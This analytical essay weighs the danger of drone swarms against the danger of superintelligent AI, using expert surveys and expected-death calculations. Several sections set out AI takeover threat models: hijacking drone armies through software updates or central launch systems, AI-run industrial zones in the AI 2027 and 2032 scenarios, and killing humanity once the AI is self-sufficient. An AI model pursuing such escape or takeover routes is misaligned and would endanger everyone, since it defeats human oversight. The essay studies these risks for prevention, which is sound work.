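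The argument depends first on the size of the army. Suppose a country stored 10 million drones, a year of Ukraine's output, and someone used them all against civilians. If one person died for every four drones, as in the earlier calculation, 2.5 million people would die. At Ukraine's overall rate of 27 drones per casualty, there would be about 370,000 casualties. Either would be a disaster, but killing everyone on Earth would take billions of drones, and no army plans to have close to that many.

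For Turchin's argument to hold, the drones would also have to be already charged and armed, and able to launch themselves. Most of the drones in Ukraine need a crew to charge, arm and launch them, so a malicious program could not do much with a warehouse full of them. Even drones that could launch themselves would attack only until their batteries ran out, unless other machines recharged and rearmed them.

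To use drones, a hostile AI would have to gain control of them. The blog post *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, which calls for a ban on remote-controlled weapons, argues that autonomous and remotely piloted weapons are equally dangerous in this respect, because an AI that was good at hacking could take over either. A pilot in the aircraft, by contrast, would hopefully refuse to bomb his own parliament, even if the orders looked genuine.

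The newest drones are harder to hijack in flight, because a drone with no antenna can't receive a hijacker's orders. Its autonomy therefore protects it from this kind of takeover as well as from jamming. It is still vulnerable before it flies, when somebody installs or updates its software. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but says existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly.

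A single update can reach millions of machines. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Those computers stopped working, as badly broken machines usually do, but a fault that turned drones on everyone would have to remove the limits on their targets while leaving their flying and aiming intact. Turchin mentions simple restrictions that would help, such as making drones switch off after ten hours or keeping them within a set area. These would contain most accidents but might not stop a hacker who could rewrite them.

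How easily an intruder could take over an army's drones depends most on the command system. Ukraine buys its drones from many firms, and separate crews launch them, so an intruder would have to break into many different systems. An army with one type of drone and one headquarters that could launch them all would be cheaper to run and quicker to respond. Its drones would also be much easier to steal, because an intruder could use the same system that lets a general launch a million of them at once.

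The blog post on remote-controlled weapons recommends keeping arsenals small and having people on site arm each weapon by hand. That would defeat most takeovers, but it would require much of the labour that autonomy was supposed to save.

So Turchin is right that a robot army lowers the threshold, but today's drone forces meet few of his conditions. Competition between armies is pushing them to meet more. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes a much later stage at which every country depends entirely on an automated military, and thinks AI systems could then trivially take over the world if they wanted to. They wouldn't have to steal an army because they would already be running the existing ones.

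### Who repairs the power station?

An AI that killed everyone would still need electricity. In January 2026 Cotra proposed watching for what she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. An AI that wiped out humanity before reaching that point would destroy itself too.

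The work involved is mostly industrial, and armed drones are no use for any of it. Robots would have to maintain the grid and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants to run them. They would need to cope with surprises such as a geomagnetic storm.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, disagree about when AI could manage without humans. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives a median of fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

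Lee's scepticism comes from watching robots. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is a poor replacement for someone who can work for thirty years. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects making the hundreds of millions of robots needed to take 10 to 20 years.

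He also doubts that the AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads.

Cotra thinks poor AI limits robots more than poor hardware does, so better AI would make existing hardware much more useful. Chip factories are short of capacity, so companies have a strong reason to train AI on the jobs that Lee considers hard to learn. An AI that learned quickly could also start badly and improve by trial and error. She adds that a superintelligence might skip clumsy robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology.

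Lee's evidence is stronger for the near future, since nobody has yet built a robot that can do a plumber's job for a year without constant repairs. But part of it concerns whether robots are profitable, and an AI that already controlled an economy could use robots that no delivery company would buy. His estimate of a ten-to-twenty-year build-up also assumes human engineers and managers.

A hostile AI could use people to do physical work until robots could replace them. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society in which workers wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could take over. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because people would have to be on site for jobs as scattered as working at a mine in Chile and climbing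 telephone poles.

He hopes that people would refuse to live like this. If they did, an AI could use armed drones to guard power stations and frighten workers, as a human dictator could. Drones may therefore be more useful to an AI that has to keep people alive than to one that is trying to kill them.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI could kill everyone without miraculous technology. In its scenario, the AI gains control of one country behind a human figurehead, spends about a year building robots and the factories to make more of them, and then attacks everyone else with biological and nuclear weapons, using drone swarms against the survivors. The AI is most vulnerable during the year of building, because an industry on that scale is hard to hide and other countries could bomb it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes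 the AI Futures Project's more hopeful scenario, which relies on the same weakness. In it, the United States and China allow AI-driven industry only in special zones that both sides monitor.

Sceptics treat this dependence on people as a serious obstacle. Another RAND study, as The Sociable summarises it, considered extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate overheating of the planet. In each case the AI would need to want humanity dead, control important physical systems, deceive people and survive without human maintenance. After a pandemic, the AI would still have to find and kill isolated communities, and drones might do that, though they are not one of the three main routes. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a RAND scientist, argues that extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe.

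### The drones in the stories

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which drones matter most before they attack anyone, because fear of them helps persuade governments to give AIs control of industry. By mid-2028 a misaligned superintelligence is advising the American government. It convinces the military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying drones, robots and missiles, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments put aside their doubts about removing humans from decisions and let the AIs run new industrial zones. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

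The two countries soon have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones. The countries' AIs then arrange a peace that suits the AIs, and a single misaligned successor replaces both. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors, such as submarine crews and people in bunkers.

In the scenario, disease does most of the killing, probably because factories couldn't make enough robots in time, whereas a pathogen needs no factory. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, the factories would make about 32 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. If it doubled every six months, they would make about 60 million. Insect-sized drones could be far more numerous, but the scenario doesn't count them.

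*A 2032 takeoff story* gives robots a larger part in one of its two endings. AI progress is slower in that ending, so by the time China has a superintelligence it also has nearly a billion robots. China's leaders give the superintelligence control of them all, and it builds an economy in which robots and drones double in number every month. It also builds air defences that can stop ballistic missiles, and the United States surrenders. This superintelligence does what its makers want, but a disobedient one given the same robots would have had the same initial advantage.

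The Americans in that ending use drones too. They smuggle them into China to attack data centres, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack bombers, but they fail to stop the AI's training. Cheap drones are a plausible weapon against a hostile AI while it still depends on a few large buildings.

In the other ending, AI improves so fast that robot armies hardly matter. The superintelligence invents whatever it needs, spreads into space and eventually destroys the Earth for its raw materials.

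Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks an AI could begin with very little. In an interview with Rodriguez, he describes superintelligences in a data centre using today's best robots to weld and build, or coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

These stories can't show how likely any of this is, because their authors chose the endings. AI 2027 presents its account of the AI's strategy as guesswork, and its authors say they aren't particularly attached to this version. Still, even people who expect an AI to kill everyone seldom give drones the main role in these stories. The stories also show that a drone arms race could matter mostly because it gives governments a reason to trust an AI with their factories.

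### What AI does for drones

AI could also make drones cheaper. Turchin expected it to do so by running factories, organising supply lines and taking over engineering, which he thought was expensive mainly because of the human labour. But engineering is a small part of the price of a drone made by the million. If a new drone costs $10 million to design and the factory makes a million, the design adds $10 to the price of each. An AI that did the design work for free would cut the price of a $500 drone by 2 per cent. Cheaper motors, batteries and assembly would lower the price much more, but they depend on robots and materials as well as on intelligence.

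AI could save far more time than money. If engineers using AI could counter a new defence in two weeks instead of five months, their army would spend much less of the war with drones that no longer worked.

Autonomy is getting cheaper. In 2018 the best self-driving computers used about 500 watts and weighed kilograms, and Turchin reported that a chip small enough for a drone was at least five to ten years away. Eight years later, investigators found computers costing a few hundred dollars in the Russian drones that chose their own targets. The forecast was about right, although these drones could recognise only certain kinds of object, which is much easier than searching a city.

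Better software would also waste fewer drones. If one drone in two reached its target, instead of Choussat's one in four, each hit would cost half as much. Well-coordinated drones could achieve this partly by not attacking the same target twice.

Defenders would gain from the same improvements. Suppose an interceptor costs $2,000 and hits half the time, so stopping one drone costs $4,000 on average. If better guidance raised the hit rate to 90%, the cost would fall to about $2,200. That is much less than a long-range drone costs, which is tens of thousands of dollars, but still far more than a $500 drone. AI could also help defenders decide which of several hundred drones to shoot first, which people can't do quickly enough, and find security flaws that would let an intruder take over the defenders' weapons.

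Turchin thinks defences always lag because people build them in response to new weapons. Ukraine's defences did lag behind jet-powered drones, but by months rather than decades. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the lag will shrink, but a city with no defences will be no safer.

The best protection against a very large swarm would probably be a network that linked sensors and interceptors across a whole country and let software fire without human approval. Interceptors are poor weapons against people on the ground, so an AI that seized the network could not easily use it for a massacre. But the AI could switch the network off, or use it to shoot down drones that people sent to attack its data centres.

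## How do analysts weigh the two dangers?

People who have thought hard about drones and AI still disagree about which to fear more, often because some distrust people and others distrust machines.

### People before machines

Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril, an American company whose drones, aircraft and submarines can find and attack targets without an operator. When an interviewer asked him whether such weapons might go rogue, he said he worried much more about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about an AI that decides to wipe everyone out (CBS News, *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet*, May 2025).

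A year later he told the Hoover Institution (2026) that a thinking machine with interests of its own was a long way off and "way down the list" of his fears. He was more worried about biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups and about bacteria that destroy crops. He didn't mention drones, which he sells. He told the audience not to trust him because he makes billions from arms, and suggested they ask the people who deploy the weapons instead. However, the unit he named flies Anduril's jets.

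Luckey's interviewer also raised Henry Kissinger's worry that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes from two countries meet. Luckey answered that engineers can write software that responds exactly the same way every time. That doesn't settle much, because trading programs also follow fixed rules and still caused flash crashes when they reacted to one another in ways nobody had foreseen.

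Luckey's ranking can also be used as an argument against his business. He wants the United States to stop being the world's police and become its "gun store". Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI War Technology Delivers Killer Robots* objects that selling autonomous weapons around the world could arm the people he fears. Luckey says all his products have a kill switch. That might stop a malfunction, but it would not stop an owner who wants to kill people.

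### Both, or neither

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, warn of both dangers. In 2017 Bengio signed an open letter asking the United Nations to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. In 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* covers the weapons, which he fears because they obey whoever launches them, in only part of a chapter on misuse. Most of the book is about how to keep control of machines more capable than people, which he fears might not obey anyone.

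Bogosian opposed a campaign against autonomous weapons partly because he expected a superintelligent AI to have so many routes to power, including persuasion, hacking and robots of its own, that keeping armed drones out of its reach would hardly matter. He also thought a soldier's death from an autonomous weapon was no worse than one from artillery. He had served in an artillery unit where, he said, nobody ever deliberated about a particular killing.

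He also tried to calculate whether robot armies would lead to more deaths by making war easier to start. Assuming that half of those who die in war are civilians, he found that robots would increase total casualties only if governments minded losing soldiers much more than losing equivalent machines. The difference had to exceed a third of the whole cost of a war. He thought it could go either way. (He disclosed that he had just begun a research proposal for the US Army, and said his opinions were older than that.)

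Bogosian even expected military AI work to teach lessons useful elsewhere, because he thought armies would demand more safety and reliability from weapons than anyone demands of other AI. The war in Ukraine has not supported this prediction so far, since Russia's self-targeting drones sometimes failed to explode and carried unencrypted software.

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor and former US Air Force officer, doubts that either technology will bring an apocalypse. In The Progress Network's *Why AI and Drones Won't Bring the Apocalypse*, she calls herself a former "doomer" who reviewed old predictions of disaster, including her own, and found that none had come true. In 2013 and 2014, she wrote that people would soon use drones for assassinations in civilian life. She now can't think of a case, and suspects that killers have easier methods. She also thinks that few people want to commit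 mass murder, and that frightening predictions lead others to take precautions.

Kreps is mostly right about assassinations, although attackers did use drones against Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021. Both men survived. Her method of checking past predictions works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm that such a prediction had come true. And if alarm helped to prevent some past disasters, their absence doesn't show that the next alarm is unnecessary. Kreps also doubts that AI is still in its period of fastest improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a year in which AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem.

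### Noah Smith changes his mind

The economics blogger Noah Smith has worried about drones since 2014, when he warned that robot armies could strip ordinary people of their political power. His Noahpinion post *The future of war is the future of society* repeats the warning. He took longer to worry about AI. In 2023 he argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), he still wasn't very afraid of superintelligence.

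Two months later, Smith (2026) argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was now mostly beyond its control. When readers asked what had changed, he answered in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that his rabbit had been ill and he had been in a bad mood, but also that he had failed to foresee AI agents that write and run software by themselves. His greatest fear was now that a terrorist would use such an agent to create a pandemic. He thought extermination by robots was still some way off, because for years AI would need people to act for it in the physical world.

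Smith had earlier put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the chance of civilisation collapsing at perhaps 1 per cent. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that his new figure for either was about 10 per cent. Most of that risk came from an engineered virus, with an army of killer robots "a distant second". He expects AI to become a genie before it becomes a god, and considers the genie more dangerous because it would grant an angry teenager's wish.

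Smith is therefore somewhat reassured when an AI agent disobeys, because a disobedient AI might refuse to help a murderer, and a small disaster might frighten people into acting before a large one happens. Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from the escape of OpenAI's agents.

Smith said he arrived at 10 per cent after questioning several AI models, whose estimates began at 1.5 per cent, and that he "badgered" them until they reached 10. He then looked at a survey in which many experts had answered either about zero or about 10 per cent, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right. The tenfold rise therefore shows that he became more worried, but the number is very rough.

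In the May essay that DeLong republished, he wrote that every army without drones was obsolete. This is consistent with his other views, since a weapon can decide wars without being likely to end civilisation.

Luckey and Smith fear people with biological weapons more than a rebellious AI, and Smith also fears them more than killer robots. Comparing only drones and superintelligence leaves out that danger, which work on superintelligence could make worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might take control from humanity, but an equally powerful AI that does what its owners want would give them more power than anyone can be trusted with.

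### What surveys found

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely different scenarios were to have led to it. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 replied. Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control, one was a war that AI had helped to cause, and one was deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "something else" was 20 per cent.

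The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50 per cent, but the list had only one war scenario, which may have encouraged people to give misalignment a larger share. Respondents disagreed a great deal, and their median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey didn't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. It covered only existential catastrophes, so a drone war that killed a hundred million people would not have counted if humanity recovered.

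A larger and newer survey covers smaller disasters. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks within their expertise. If companies and governments carry on as they are, these are the average chances of a catastrophe by 2030, and the chances if they make pragmatic efforts to prevent one:

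| Kind of risk | As things are | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The gap between the top two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. Neither matches drones or superintelligence very well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware and biological weapons as well as autonomous ones, and an AI with dangerous capabilities could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

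The figures also look high partly because an event could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. The threshold was either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a bad hurricane can cause. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6 per cent included dangerous capabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. In a survey that ended in June, the median expert gave this a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. The chances by 2100 were 2 and 10 per cent. In the rapid case, experts attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

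Military systems were more prominent when the institute asked about smaller disasters, those causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. So drones seem to matter more to forecasters when the threshold is low, though the institute did not ask them to compare a swarm with a rogue superintelligence.

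National security professionals tend to put human enemies first. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed 111 of them, and 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States. But a third expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with ten million deaths by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both dangers, supported the survey.

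Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an earlier survey about extinction because its questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers are worried. Both are right, but van Erven's objection matters more for comparing drones with superintelligence, because it is hard to know what respondents were comparing if each imagined a different disaster.

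### A comparison with invented numbers

The figures in this example are purely illustrative. They cover the next ten years and a world population of 8.3 billion.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a drone attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected deaths are

0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000.

An AI that killed everyone would kill 8.3 billion, so its expected deaths exceed 10,000 once its probability is above

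10,000 ÷ 8.3 billion = about 1 in 830,000.

If drones also add half a percentage point to the chance of a war that kills a billion people, expected deaths rise by 0.005 × 1 billion = 5 million, to a total of 5.01 million. The AI risk that matches this total rises to about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

The assumed size of the war makes a large difference. Smith, for example, told Shapira that he'd be surprised if all today's nuclear weapons killed more than 150 million people, while higher estimates reach several billion.

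| What drones add | Expected deaths | Matching risk of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The city attack only | 10,000 | 1 in 830,000 |
| The attack and a war killing 150 million | 760,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| The attack and a war killing 1 billion | 5.01 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| The attack and a war killing 4 billion | 20.01 million | 1 in 415 |

If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the city attack accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the expected deaths from drones. The ranking therefore hardly changes if a swarm could kill 10,000 people rather than 100,000, but the effect of drones on the risk of nuclear war can decide it. If Bogosian is right that clashes between machines are easier to settle, drones might prevent more deaths than they cause.

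Most published estimates of the AI risk are far above 0.06 per cent, but not all. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to about 0.05 per cent per decade if spread evenly, just below the break-even point. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures fall on both sides. If AI progress is rapid, a 1 per cent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 means at least 8.3 million expected deaths, more than drones cause in the example and in less than half the time. If progress is slow, the same calculation gives about 660,000. (These forecasts cover every AI-related catastrophe, so some of the deaths could come from drones.)

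### The trouble with multiplying guesses

A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) objects that people worried about AI tend to begin by asking for the probability of an existential disaster. Zero is obviously wrong, it argues, so the other person names some number, multiplies it by the scale of the disaster and gets frightened.

Nick Bostrom took this kind of reasoning to an extreme in a 2009 story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Anyone who always multiplies probabilities by stakes can be exploited in this way.

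But a risk of 0.06 per cent is roughly an American's chance of dying in a road accident over five years, which people wear seat belts to reduce, so it is very different from the mugger's promise. A risk of one in 830,000 is much closer to a number that nobody can distinguish from zero.

The number is also very uncertain, which is the more practical difficulty. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected without it, and adjust it further the rougher it is. Suppose someone starts by assuming that a new technology has one chance in a million of killing everyone, then gets an estimate of one in ten from an argument about AI. If they trust the two equally and go halfway in powers of ten, they get about 1 in 3,200, or 0.03 per cent. That is half the break-even risk in the example, so they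 would rank drones first. If they had started at one in ten thousand, they would get about 0.3 per cent and rank AI first.

### Does not knowing make us safer?

The economist Tyler Cowen would reject this comparison. In a Free Press essay, Cowen (2023) writes that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses had any idea what they would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than how things might hold together, so people who think about the subject for long tend to argue themselves into pessimism.

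Cowen favors going ahead with AI, but he doesn't conclude that it is safe. He supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He argues that holding back wouldn't preserve a stable world, because American dominance and the long period without radical technological change were ending anyway. He also argues that AI could help with other existential risks. He sees no prospect of an international agreement to wait, and he expects that China would build the technology if America paused.

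Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would find it comforting that they didn't know what the ship was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make the chance that they kill everyone 1 per cent, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

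History doesn't settle the question either, because the estimate depends on which precedents people choose. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests that the risk is close to zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced an older one, which would put the risk close to 100 per cent. Some of the older species evolved into the newer ones or interbred with them, so these cases are weaker evidence than he makes them sound. He estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 33 per cent.

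Alexander's criticism is sound against anyone who finds Cowen's agnosticism reassuring, but it doesn't answer Cowen's point that stopping has dangers too. Alexander also goes too far when he says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 per cent. The answer then depends on how the person words the claim, which is much the same fault he finds in lists of a hundred possible outcomes.

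The blog For Our Posterity objects that Cowen also thought recent AI progress was unpredictable, yet some people predicted it, and they are the ones who are worried. Their record deserves some weight on how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because those predictions haven't been tested yet.

### Deaths that have already happened

Many people feel it should matter that drones kill people every day, while no AI has taken over anything. Ukraine says its drones killed or badly wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers in ten months. Someone deciding what to do this year has good reason to start with drones.

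But that record mostly covers piloted drones in an ordinary war. Artillery would have killed some of those soldiers if neither army had drones, so the tally overstates how many deaths the technology added. It is also a poor guide to the death toll of a swarm attack on a city. As far as anyone knows, self-targeting drones have killed only a handful of people, so the 100,000 deaths in the example are a guess as well.

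The risk from drone swarms is easier to judge than the risk from superintelligence, because engineers have already tested nearly every part of a swarm in combat, while a superintelligence requires abilities that no machine has yet shown. This is a reason to trust estimates for drones more, but it doesn't make the AI risk smaller. Nuclear weapons had never killed anyone in war before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have failed to predict it.

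### People who haven't been born

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

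Counting those descendants makes any risk of extinction look far worse. If extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, the break-even AI risk in the example falls from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 22,000. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives if it stays habitable for another billion years. With that many, the break-even risk is about 1 in 2 billion, so the comparison again depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, as in Pascal's mugging.

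Even then drones still count, because a war they helped to start might also end in extinction. Suppose one in a thousand wars that kill a billion people would do so. Drones would then add a 0.005 × 0.001 = 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction, and AI would have to add more than that to be the greater danger, however many future people there might be. Turchin's guess of a 1 per cent chance of extinction through drone armies would raise that threshold further.

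Many people reject the premise that future people count as much as people alive today. Some philosophers think that failing to create someone harms nobody, so only the 8.3 billion people now alive count in full. Others accept that future people matter but give them less weight because they may never exist. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today.

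Counting expected deaths also gives a bloodless but permanent seizure of power a score of zero.

### Which danger is easier to reduce?

The next million dollars may save more lives if it is spent on the smaller danger. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 1 per cent, which means 83 million expected deaths, and drones account for 5.01 million, as before. A programme that removes a fifth of the drone danger saves about 1 million expected lives. If the same money removes only a hundredth of the AI danger, it saves 830,000. Drones would then be the better investment, although the AI danger is about 17 times larger.

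Drones may not be the easier problem. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, respondents estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the risks from weapons and from misalignment by similar proportions, a little under half each. They may have been judging how tractable each problem is, or simply assuming that precautions reduce most dangers by about that much. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

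Bogosian expected arms control to fail whenever a weapon is vital to national security, and drones now are. Kreps told The Progress Network that export controls on large armed drones worked fairly well, but that manufacturers responded by making smaller ones the rules didn't cover. She thinks agreements on AI would be just as hard to verify. This may be too pessimistic for the most advanced AI. Unlike drones, whose parts are sold in hobby shops, it still depends on chips from a few factories and on data centres that are hard to hide.

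Part of the drone problem might be much easier to reduce. An agreement to keep drones away from early-warning radars and nuclear bomber bases would not have to limit how many drones anyone could build. In the example, an agreement that removed a fifth of the added risk of war would save 1 million expected lives, a hundred times as many as a perfect defence against the attack on the city.

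## Does concern about one danger come at the expense of the other?

A charity can't spend the same million dollars on both drones and superintelligence. Many campaigners make the broader complaint that merely talking about one danger takes attention away from the other.

### The same complaint from both sides

Some people in AI safety dismissed "Slaughterbots" in 2017 as a distraction from superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre met a milder form of this objection among effective altruists. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he sorts the objections into three kinds: that autonomous weapons might do more good than harm, that nobody could stop them anyway, and that they were "somebody else's problem" and campaigners could achieve more elsewhere.

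The opposite complaint appeared in September 2026, just after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development because they feared for humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". A few days later Jacobin, introducing its interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, complained that such talk neglects the AI weapons already in use.

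Lennard is suspicious of the executives' timing because they spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But her examples are also evidence against her view, since many of the same executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and opposition to data centres still grew over the next three years. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

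Both complaints assume that people have a fixed amount of attention, so that a person who starts worrying about one danger must worry less about another.

### What 10,800 people worried about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked all the participants how much various risks worried them.

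The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes dismissed the existential risks as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. The finding is a little more credible because she evidently did not want to defend people who warn of extinction.

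The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push other worries out of people's minds, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do. People can also tell a researcher that they are worried about two things without giving anything up, whereas a newspaper editor who puts superintelligence on the front page has to move another story inside.

The immediate harms that Hoes listed were bias, misinformation and job loss, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about drones. They were also designed to test only whether concern about superintelligence reduces concern about immediate harms, not the reverse. Someone who has just watched a video of a drone attack might find superintelligence far-fetched by comparison, or might find it easier to believe that machines could kill on a vast scale.

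### How would the distraction work?

People can be worried about a danger and still do nothing about it, so the complaint could be right about politics even if it is wrong about opinion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as what they call the Distraction Argument. It begins by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects:

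- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps AI companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The argument's next premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

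Funding for generative AI increased nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it would have attracted the attention of both investors and people who fear extinction. Executives are also prominent in the policy debate, but that is usual for powerful companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries tended to play down the dangers of their products, so exaggerating them would be an unusual way to avoid regulation.

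They found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and they expect that a company that tried would make politicians keener to regulate it now. As for the politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. (This example has aged. Newsom signed a milder law on the largest models a year later.)

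Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported, but they concede some real trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI from escaping control. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on both dangers and so has an interest in finding that they don't compete. The paper's examples are also mostly about bias and fake content, and evidence that politicians still care about deepfakes doesn't show that they still care about drones.

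Swoboda and colleagues also discuss a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which made a different objection that seems more relevant to war. It argued that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which makes a conflict with AI weapons more likely. If so, talk of superintelligence could make drones more dangerous even if it distracted nobody from them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can warn about AI without presenting it that way, for instance by saying that it could help someone make a biological weapon. That is true of some warnings, but a government that believes superintelligence is coming has an obvious reason to want it first.

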